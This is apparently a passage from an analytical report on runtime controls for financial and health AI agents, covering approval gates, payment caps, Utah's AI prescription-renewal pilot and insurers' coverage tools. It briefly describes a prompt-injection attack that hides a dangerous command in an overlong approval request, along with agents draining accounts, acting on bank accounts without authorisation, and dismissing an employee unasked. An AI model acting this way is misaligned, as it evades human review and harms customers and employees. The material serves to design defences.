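The detection rates are invented, and a deployer that hired seven reviewers might well stop 9 of the 10 harmful requests. But extra staff would not make harmful requests less rare. With the narrow trigger, 8 of the 20 requests are harmful, so the reviewer often finds something, whereas with the broad one, 49 of every 50 requests deserve approval and the reviewer can easily get into the habit of approving them.

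The example also depends heavily on the trigger that selects decisions for review. If the deployer chose its 2% at random, the reviewer would see one harmful decision every five days on average. Something other than the reviewer, such as a fixed rule about amounts or an automatic checker, has to pick out the right 20. Even then, the other 980 decisions go ahead without approval, and 2 of them are harmful. Only caps, narrow permissions and blocks can limit the damage from those two, so a deployer that relies on approval still needs other runtime controls.

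### What makes approval real

Agents can make fewer approval requests if they separate missing permission from missing information. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that an agent should ask a short question when a required detail is missing, such as which Sarah should get a bonus. If it can't tell whether an earlier step worked, it should run one limited check, and hand over to a person if that fails. They would have it request approval only for binding commitments and high-impact changes that nobody has explicitly authorised, such as dismissing an employee. They cite a failure from a Microsoft catalogue in which an agent did this after someone had asked it only for advice on poor performance. The deployer's policy should list these actions by tool, so that the model does not have to judge which ones are serious.

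The reviewer then needs enough time and the right information. For a payment, that means at least the recipient, the amount, the supporting documents, and any earlier step that affects the payment, such as a recent change to the supplier's account number. Software should take these details directly from the tool call and the records, because a prompt injection can corrupt a summary written by the agent. In 2025, the security company Checkmarx demonstrated a related attack that it called "lies in the loop". Planted text made a coding agent's approval request so long that the dangerous command could scroll out of the user's view.

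Reviewers' authority to refuse depends partly on office politics. FSB's draft says that overseers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and suggests performance measures that reward good decisions. Reviewers who are judged only on how many cases they clear will learn to clear them. Bonuses may not be enough to prevent this. In an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in the Loop* that financial incentives had no consistent effect. Making participants correct the errors they flagged led them to accept more wrong suggestions, apparently because accepting took less effort. Refusing a request should therefore be as easy as approving it, and someone other than the reviewer should do the follow-up work.

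Deployers can test whether human approval is working. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. But a high approval rate can simply mean that the recommendations were good. It would be more informative to include some harmful requests, which software will block even if reviewers approve them, and count how many the reviewers refuse.

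Finally, an approval gate has to block the action when nobody answers. The delay control described earlier instead lets a payment go through unless someone cancels it, so a reviewer's absence has the same effect as approval. The approval should also cover only the exact action the reviewer saw, and lapse if the amount or recipient changes.

Leaving an approval request unanswered can also hurt people. If an officer never answers a request to pay a student's grant, the student may be unable to pay the rent, whereas an unanswered request to refuse the grant leaves the student with a chance of getting it. The deployer should hold both actions until an officer approves them, but it should also set a deadline after which an unanswered payment request goes to another officer.

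## When should an agent that handles money be stopped before it acts?

An agent that pays a household's bills is of little use if the household has to approve every payment. Software has to let most payments through and hold the few that could do serious harm. Which actions could do serious harm depends on the agent's job. Some financial agents move money, some invest or borrow for a customer, and some make decisions about people, such as refusing a loan or setting an insurance premium.

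### Why the harms differ

| | Moving money | Investing or borrowing | Deciding about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the harm happens | Seconds | Minutes to years | Weeks to years, often unnoticed |
| How large it can get | The balance plus any overdraft | More than the customer's own money, if the agent borrows | Modest for one person, but repeated across thousands |
| How far anyone can undo it | Only if the recipient or the bank gives the money back | Only at the new market price | The firm can change its decision, but the applicant may already have lost a home |

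If an agent sends £900 to a thief by instant transfer, the thief can move it on within minutes. Mistakenly sending £900 to the electricity company does less harm, because the company will normally credit it to the account. Whether the money can be recovered also depends on the payment method. In the UK, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card provider share the seller's liability for many purchases, but the consumer group Which? warns that a bank might refuse such a claim if an agent stood between the buyer and the seller.

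An agent that has bought the wrong shares can sell them the next day, but only for what they are worth by then. If the agent borrows to buy shares, the customer can lose more than their own money. Suppose a customer has £10,000, and the agent borrows another £20,000 and puts all £30,000 into shares. If the shares fall by 40%, they are worth £18,000. Selling them to repay the loan leaves the customer with none of the original £10,000 and a debt of £2,000.

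A lender can easily reverse a wrongful refusal of credit, but only if someone notices it, and the applicant may never learn why they were refused. The EU AI Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, but not payments, although there is far less time to intervene when a payment is wrong.

### What regulators ask for

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out what it expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator worries most about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale, rather than only give information. A regulated firm must show that it understands how much autonomy its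 agents have, what risks they create, and which controls it needs in real time and under stress. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company built the agent.

Firms also have to prepare for customers who use their own agents. They need to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and whether to accept its payments at all. As Albu describes them, the expectations let firms choose which control to use. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), separate guidance for consumers mentions several ways to give an agent authority, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent act within preset limits.

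The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) also gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn from the regulator's supervision, contact with industry and AI testing programmes. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's general message that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

On 30 October the FCA joined the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators in a statement on personal AI agents, which act for a consumer. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published under the name of the DRCF, the forum where the four regulators cooperate, outlines how existing law applies to these agents. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the regulators complained that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

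Behind much of this work is the Mills Review, which Sheldon Mills led for the FCA. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, describes a spectrum of autonomy through five roles that a person can have:

- *Operator*: the person uses AI as a tool.
- *Collaborator*: the person and the AI plan and act together.
- *Consultant*: the AI compares options and recommends one, and the person decides. (The name describes the AI's part here.)
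- *Approver*: the AI prepares an action, and the person authorises it.
- *Observer*: the AI acts continuously within agreed limits, and the person monitors the results.

A customer is an approver if the agent has an approval gate, and an observer if it has only a spending cap. These roles describe who does what, but they are a poor guide to harm. An observer whose agent moves £5 a week into savings risks much less than an approver whose agent prepares a mortgage.

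In July, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed a framework under which agents in areas such as wealth management could face more safety checks before they carry out a task, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026). In November, MAS announced a common "know your agent" protocol that will help financial institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate, according to Tan's *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (2026). Many of these institutions have no terms or channels for agents yet.

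SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7, is now the main US supervisory guidance on model risk at banks. It apparently excludes agentic AI, so a bank can't rely on it to decide when an agent needs a gate. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues still use it as a reference point for agents because it preserves the lesson that model risk can build up across interacting models.

### Are the existing duties enough?

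Mills finds that the UK framework "remains sound". Its main protection for consumers, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to support customers in pursuing their financial goals. A duty worded this way still applies when agents gain new abilities. No firm that contributed to the review wanted to change the rules that make senior managers personally accountable. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* also favours the existing framework over new regimes for AI. The banks' trade body, UK Finance (2025), asked for clarity but warned against premature regulation. Banks have an obvious interest in that position, but a detailed rule written for the agents of 2025 would probably have become outdated.

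Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated ones may be necessary. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee has called for comprehensive FCA guidance on AI and consumer protection. Even supporters of the present rules concede some strain. The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that the Mills Review predicts growing pressure on the Consumer Duty and on the boundary of regulation as AI moves from assisting to acting. In an earlier briefing on payments, Freshfields (2026) asked whether the Consumer Duty might require a bank to accept autonomous payments that its customers want to make.

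The existing duties seem enough to make a bank control its own agent. It is less clear what they require when the agent belongs to a technology company that may not need FCA authorisation, or when an agent acting within its permissions makes a payment the customer never wanted. Some of this may change soon. The FCA is to review the boundary of regulation within three to six months of the Mills Review, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, and Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* describes work with the Treasury on whether payment rules need to change for agents.

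### The most a household agent can lose

Suppose a household keeps £6,000 in an account with no overdraft and has an agent pay its bills. The bank's software rejects any payment above £200. To find the greatest possible loss, assume that a prompt injection makes the agent pay a thief as much as it can, as often as it can, and that no new money comes in. If $B$ is the balance, $c$ the cap on each payment and $n$ the number of payments the agent makes before someone stops it, the greatest loss is

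$$L = \min(B,\; n c)$$

A £200 cap on each payment slows a thief down only slightly. Thirty payments can empty a household's £6,000 account, which takes five minutes at one payment every ten seconds.

Now the bank adds a daily cap, $D$, of £400. If $d$ is the number of calendar days on which the agent can pay before someone stops it, the greatest loss becomes

$$L = \min(B,\; n c,\; d D)$$

| Caps in force | Greatest loss on the first day | Greatest loss over seven days |
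|---|---|---|
| £200 per payment | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| £200 per payment and £400 per day | £400 | £2,800 |
| The same, plus £1,000 per month | £400 | £1,000 |

The last row assumes that the seven days fall within one month. With the daily cap but no monthly one, the thief would need 15 days to take everything. A daily cap makes the loss depend on how soon somebody notices, so an alert to the customer's phone becomes much more useful. If the cap resets at midnight, the agent can double the first day's loss by sending £400 just before and £400 just after. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period avoids this.

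These caps would also block the £1,100 monthly rent. Raising both caps to £1,100 would fix that but would let a thief empty the account in six days. A narrower exception is much safer, such as one payment a month of exactly £1,100 to the landlord's account. Any other payment above £200 can go to an approval gate. Addleshaw Goddard similarly suggests limiting a payment agent's autonomy by the value or risk of the transaction.

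A list of approved payees doesn't change the figures in the table, but it greatly improves the chance of getting the money back, because a mistaken payment would go to the water company and not to a stranger. The list must include account numbers as well as names. If a supplier's account number changes, the software should treat the supplier as a new payee. Otherwise, the payment to the changed account number in the earlier invoice example would still go through. The agent must not be able to edit the list.

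Cooling-off delays work best for new payees. After the customer approves the first payment, the bank holds it for, say, 24 hours, during which the customer can still cancel. A plumber can usually wait a day to be paid. Delaying a bill due today might lead to a late fee, and would do little to protect the household if the payee is already on the list.

Customers may want more approval than this. In a survey cited in *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce*, the payment company GoCardless found that 64% of UK consumers were open to AI managing their recurring payments if they kept control over limits or final approval. Approval of every payment was the most popular condition for trust, at 45%. This would reassure customers at first, but monthly requests to approve the same water bill would probably lead to approval fatigue. Companies need different limits from consumers.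 Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* argues that an assistant for small purchases and an agent that manages a company's cash should not have identical controls.

### Caps that the agent cannot raise

The household's caps may fail if the customer gives the agent their bank login, because the agent can then do whatever the customer can do online, which may include raising the caps. In November the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers not to share their login details with agents because safeguards are still too weak (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). If the agent had its own credentials and the bank used something like the protocol that MAS is planning, the bank could tell the agent from the customer and apply the agent's own limits. The caps should also cover the account as a whole, since two agents capped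 at £400 each can spend £800 between them.

Some banks are keeping agents out for now. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reports that banks are already seeing unauthorised activity by personal agents such as Meta's Muse and are rewriting their terms of service to ban them. An agent with the customer's login can still break such a ban. Singapore's OCBC has blocked these agents from its services (Koh and Chee, 2026, *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users’ behalf*), which removes both the risk from them and any benefit to the customer. Blocking makes sense while a bank can't identify agents reliably, but it would be excessive once the bank can enforce a £200 cap.

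Customers and banks also need to be able to revoke permission. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues distinguish what an agent can do from what it is currently authorized to do. Their software filters the possible actions twice. The first filter removes actions that no approval can permit, and the second passes only those the agent may take without asking. Actions that pass the first filter but not the second go to a person for approval. For the household, buying cryptocurrency might fail the first filter, a payment to a new shop would need approval, and the water bill would go through.

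The second filter can change while the agent is running. An agent that keeps requesting payments of £199 has not broken the £200 limit, but its behaviour is suspicious enough to justify withdrawing its authority until someone has reviewed the requests. The bank would also have to stop payments already in the queue, or they would still go through.

### Investing and borrowing

Tan (2026) reports in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* that Menon, a former head of MAS, has asked why anyone would give an agent looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. A manager's mandate typically states which assets the manager may buy, how much may go into each, and whether borrowing is allowed. Software can check an order against these limits before passing it on, but it is much worse at judging whether the investment suits a customer who expects to need the money next year.

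A cap on each order is even weaker here than for payments. Suppose an agent sells and rebuys a whole portfolio every trading day, at a cost of 0.1% each time. Even if prices never move, the customer loses about 22% in a year of 250 trading days, though every order may comply with the mandate. A monthly limit on total trading would prevent most of this loss.

If an agent is trying to sell in a falling market, making it wait a day can increase the loss. Routine trades therefore suit limits that software can apply immediately, with approval required only for unusual steps, such as buying a new type of asset. Borrowing is different because the customer rarely loses much by waiting a day for a loan. UK borrowers can usually withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, but they have to repay the money with interest, which is hard if the agent has already invested it badly. Requiring approval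 and a cooling-off period before the loan pays out would protect them better.

Suspending an investment agent doesn't stop losses the way suspending a payment agent does, because the customer still owns the shares and their price can keep falling with nobody managing them. The firm has to decide beforehand who will take over.

Mills also worries that if enough customers delegate their savings to such agents, money could move continuously between accounts, and agents that rely on similar models could all move it at once. Each transfer might be sensible and within its customer's limits, so no control on a single account would stop it.

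### Lending agents that discriminate as a group

Decisions about people can go wrong in a similar way. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe two groups of loan applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has long credit histories. The other has "thin files", meaning few records, so a lender's estimates for them are less certain. Each lending agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

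$$\text{score} = \mu - \lambda s_g + \epsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the agent's estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness, $s_g$ is the uncertainty for the applicant's group, $\lambda$ is how cautious the agent is, and $\epsilon$ is random error. The agent approves anyone whose score reaches a cut-off. A local check then confirms that applicants with the same score and circumstances get the same decision.

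Two applicants, one with a long file and one with a thin file, might both have an estimate of 0.55. The paper's simulation sets the uncertainty at 0.30 for long files and 0.65 for thin ones. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, and ignoring random error, the applicant with the long file scores 0.55 − 0.09 = 0.46 and the other scores 0.55 − 0.195 = 0.355. If the cut-off is 0.40, the agent approves the first and refuses the second, but it still passes its check because the scores differ.

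The simulation had 200 such agents, which became more cautious over 400 steps in response to a shared signal about loan losses. Across 20 runs, the average gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, and no agent ever failed its check. The gap stayed at 5.2 points when software monitored it across all agents, cut the authority of a tenth of them whenever it passed 5 points, and applied corrective feedback.

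The paper presents the simulation as an illustration of a mechanism, not an estimate of what happens in real lending, and the monitor had perfect information about the gap. The result also depends on a weak local check. Every agent penalises thin files in the same way, so a check that compared a single agent's approval rates for the two groups would probably have found the problem.

The case for monitoring the whole group of agents is stronger when they work in sequence. Suppose three agents screen each application in turn, and a bank tolerates a gap of 5 points at each stage. Each agent passes 90% of the applicants with long files who reach it and 85% of those with thin files. Every agent is within the tolerance, but 73% of applicants with long files get through all three stages (0.9³), compared with 61% of those with thin files (0.85³), a gap of more than 11 points.

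An approval gate on refusals would not reliably catch this, because the officer sees one low score at a time and each refusal follows from it. Someone has to compare outcomes by group across many decisions. With 50 applicants in each group and an approval rate of about 70%, chance alone typically produces a gap of around 9 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when each group has 5,000. The bank also needs to know, or estimate, who belongs to which group, and it will already have refused many people by the time the comparison is reliable.

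De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also propose an earlier warning, which compares the mix of decisions the agents actually make with the mix the bank expected:

$$M_2 = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{JS}}}{\log 2}$$

$D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions differ. $M_2$ is 1 if the two mixes are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. In a second simulation, this monitor raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for one that only counted forbidden actions. That simulation favours $M_2$ because it made the mix shift before the violations began. $M_2$ could miss discrimination completely if the bank tracks only total approvals, because a fall in approvals for one group and an equal rise for the other leave the total unchanged.

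Once a reliable count shows too large a gap between two groups' approval rates, software can stop the agents from refusing anyone on their own and send every recommended refusal to an officer. The officer should see both groups' approval rates alongside the application. Somebody also needs to correct the scoring, or the agents will keep recommending the same refusals.

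## Which health tasks call for the strongest controls?

Health care differs from payments in two ways. An agent's error can cause harm that can't be undone, such as a stroke, whereas a bank can refund a customer whose money its agent lost. Holding a drug order or operation for approval can also injure a patient who needs it.

### What health agents can do

The Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026) sorts health AI by how closely a person is involved in the decision. That involvement matters, but so does whether anyone can notice an error before it hurts the patient.

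| Task | What an error can do | Who can catch it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule and record | Delay an urgent appointment; leave an allergy out of the notes | Usually staff or the patient, though a wrong note can mislead doctors for years |
| Advise a clinician | Lead to a wrong diagnosis or treatment | The clinician, if they check the advice properly |
| Advise a patient | Keep someone at home who needs an ambulance | Often nobody except the patient |
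| Decide on coverage | Deprive someone of care they need | A reviewer before the denial; afterwards, usually only a patient who appeals |
| Order or prescribe | Give the wrong drug or dose, or interrupt a drug the patient needs | A doctor or pharmacist, before the patient takes it |

Coverage decisions and prescriptions need the strongest enforced controls, because the agent directly changes what care a patient gets. Advice to patients can be just as dangerous, especially for people in a mental health crisis, but it reaches them as text, so an approval gate on tool calls doesn't affect it. A few record-keeping actions are also worth gating. For example, an agent that writes up visits could add an allergy to the record freely but need a clinician's approval to delete one.

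### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals. The terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. It ran for 12 months and allowed one extension of up to 12 more. A renewal works like this:

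1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health.
4. It renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug or change the treatment.
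5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The system must also escalate complex cases and conflicting information, and a patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Some of these triggers are vague because the model has to judge what counts as complex. The Utah Department of Commerce describes more specific triggers in a separate pilot for psychiatric refills, where patients who are pregnant or show signs of mania, for example, go straight to a clinician.

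Doctronic's list has about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The monitoring exclusion is looser than it sounds, since the list includes the diabetes drug metformin and the memo describes a kidney test as relevant to renewing it. The original list also included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

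In May the office proposed removing flecainide and adding safeguards for the blood thinners. The system would ask about bleeding and send any patient who answers yes to a doctor. The first renewal would last 30 days, the patient would have to see a doctor at around day 90, and current laboratory results would have to be on file before release. Software can enforce the date and laboratory conditions exactly, but the bleeding check relies on what the patient reports. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, later reported that one drug had come off the list.

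The system's main weakness is probably missing information. A dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not whether the patient has since developed kidney disease or become pregnant. The office considered requiring access to the patient's health record, or a free video appointment, as a condition of renewal. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage these, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The memo concedes that recent information matters most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

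### Results, criticism and liability

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information about a case, a second doctor reviewed it, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. Doctors judged 31% of the system's refusals overcautious.

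At those rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would not accept about 65 of them, and neither doctor would accept about 22. The 97% figure is lenient because the second doctor looked only at cases the first had questioned, and might have objected to some that the first approved. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review.

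About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards greatly limited the risk to typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Doctors' organisations are unconvinced by the pilot. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend it, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for the present stage, but the board objects mainly to the later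 stages.

The American College of Physicians (2026) makes the stronger criticism that agreement rates alone don't show a system is safe to act independently. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor and the system could agree and both be wrong.

Liability is also unsettled. The agreement waives some licensing rules but leaves patients free to sue. But Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. The state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not yet worked out who is responsible. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance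 for its AI.

### Staged release as a runtime control

Under staged release, an agent gets more authority as evidence of its safety grows. Utah uses staged release for Doctronic. It also uses it for Nolla Health, whose system began issuing first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments in autumn 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

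| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 patients; a doctor approves each renewal first | 100 patients; a doctor approves each prescription first |
| 2 | 1,000 patients; a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards | 500 patients; a doctor reviews prescriptions daily, afterwards |
| 3 | Doctors review 5–10% each month | Doctors review a sample each week |

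Stage 1 is an approval gate. In Stage 2 the prescription goes out before the review, so a doctor who spots a mistake has to reach the patient. For a drug the patient has taken for years, a review the next day will usually be soon enough. Stage 3 is an audit of a monthly sample, so a doctor will never see most wrong renewals. The remaining controls are the drug list, the limit on each supply and the escalation rules. Nolla's limits are tighter still, because the system can only choose from preapproved treatments and can't prescribe pills. A first prescription isn't always riskier than a renewal, since a wrong acne cream will normally do far less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner.

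The numbers of patients are small for the decisions that rest on them. Suppose doctors review $n$ cases and find no serious error. The highest error rate $p$ that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 250 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be 1.2%. After all 1,250 it could be 0.24%, which would mean 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The 250 patients in Stage 1 average little more than one for each of the 190 drugs, so Stage 1 might never test the most dangerous ones. The signed agreement counts patients overall. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter version, with 250 reviewed renewals for each class of drug, which would be much better.

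Doctors find repeated errors slowly when they review only a sample of renewals. If they review 10%, the system has to make the same kind of mistake 22 times before there is a 90% chance that the sample includes one. If they review 5%, it has to make the mistake 45 times.

The state says Doctronic must show consistent safety before each new stage. The agreement lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but doesn't set the scores needed to pass. The state has been cautious so far, and the pilot was still in Stage 1 after seven months. Fierce Healthcare describes Stage 2 as a review of a 10% sample, which would be far weaker than the agreement's review of every renewal.

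The system can also change between stages. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to findings that it was overcautious. The earlier results would then be from a different system. A tuned system, a new underlying model or a new class of drug should go back to Stage 1, at least for the cases the change affects.

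### Coverage decisions

Insurers use software to help decide what care to pay for. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients' families allege that the insurer cut off nursing home and rehabilitation care for older people using nH Predict, a tool that predicts how long a patient will need such care. Lokken, who was 91, had broken a leg and an ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and the family spent roughly $150,000 on care before Lokken died the following year.

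A tool can control coverage decisions without formally making them when managers set targets that leave employees little freedom to disagree with it. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide for staff, but Ross and Herman reported for STAT in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023) that managers wanted stays to end within 1% of the predicted length.

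In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims because Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and bad faith to proceed. The insurer had promised in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make decisions. The case moved to the exchange of evidence, and no court seems to have ruled on whether the denials were wrongful.

The plaintiffs also allege that patients win more than 90% of appeals against these denials. This isn't the tool's error rate, as they claim, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. According to KFF, a health research organisation, private Medicare plans denied about 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these, and the plans wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials they reconsidered. Nobody appealed the other 2.8 million,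 so little is known about how many of those denials were wrong. If even a fifth were, the plans refused more than 560,000 requests for needed care and nobody corrected the mistake.

A wrongful denial can do as much harm as a wrong treatment. A patient who leaves rehabilitation too early may fall and break a hip, and a cancer can grow while an appeal is pending. The harm from a denial is also harder to detect. A patient who bleeds because of a drug goes back to a doctor, but one who gives up on treatment after a denial may stop appearing in the records.

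The US government is now testing similar technology in traditional Medicare. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and should run until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. The trial excludes emergency care, and a qualified clinician must make any decision to deny payment.

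Requiring human review only for denials is sensible because software can approve a clear case at once, and a mistaken approval costs Medicare money but usually harms the patient less than a mistaken denial. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 2025, also reserves denials on medical grounds for licensed professionals. WISeR weakens this safeguard by paying the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for quality. The Cigna case showed how quickly doctors can sign denials when the process encourages it. A clinician should also read the file before an agent ends or shortens care that the insurer has already approved, and payment should continue until then.

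### What medical device law covers

In the US, software intended for diagnosing or treating disease is generally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
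- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the software.

A tool that suggests drugs to a doctor and shows its reasons may therefore be exempt. A system that assesses patients and prescribes for them seems to fall outside the exemption, because no professional reviews its recommendation before it reaches the patient. Sara Gerke, a law professor, raises this question about Nolla in ASCO AI in Oncology and points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah's refill programme. If the FDA stays out, Utah's own conditions are the main check on these systems before they reach patients.

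Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose for individual patients, such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. Rule 11 classifies software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions by the harm an error could cause. Class IIa is the default, IIb applies if the decision could lead to serious deterioration or surgery, and III applies if it could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. An outside body must assess devices in all three classes, and this requirement normally also makes an AI device high-risk under the AI Act's product safety route. Unlike US law, EU law has no general exemption for software whose advice a doctor can check.

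Neither US nor EU law handles decisions about health coverage well. The Cures Act exempts some administrative software from device law, including software that determines eligibility for health benefits. In the EU, a tool that only decides whether to pay for care has no medical purpose, so it isn't regulated as a medical device. The AI Act lists eligibility for public healthcare and the pricing of health insurance as high-risk uses, but neither category includes a private insurer's refusal to pay one claim. Scheduling and billing agents are also outside device law, even though a lost referral can delay treatment for months.

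Device regulators also assess a product for a stated use, but the hospital decides which systems to connect it to. If a hospital gives an advisory tool access to its ordering system, that use may go beyond what the regulator reviewed, and the original approval does not physically prevent the tool from placing orders.

### Accuracy and authority

AI systems are now very good at diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. In the study, the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and doctors with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

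These results weaken the case for having a generalist approve every diagnosis, since the generalist may often be less accurate than the system. They don't show how much authority the system should have. A simulated case has a known answer, and anyone who asks can get the information needed to reach it, but in Utah the decisive fact may be in a hospital record that the system never sees. Accuracy scores also count every wrong answer equally, though missing a heart attack is much worse than missing a mild infection. And a diagnosis can be revised when the next test comes back, whereas a prescribing error may be caught only after the patient has taken the drug.

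Performance can also fall when ordinary people supply the information. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested 1,298 people in the UK on written medical scenarios. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using any sources they chose. Participants often left out important details or didn't follow good suggestions. The models were from 2024, and newer ones probably ask better questions, but patients can still forget to mention a drug they take.

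Doctronic supports its proposal with a comparison of its system and clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. The top diagnosis matched in 81% of them and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Urgent care mostly involves new and short-lived complaints, so these results are little help in judging whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another 90 days.

### The cost of withholding care

Strict controls can also lead to deaths. The Utah office's memo cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the US to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. New patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI system can renew a prescription in minutes. If a control delays renewals so long that people run out of blood pressure tablets, some will have strokes that a faster system would have prevented.

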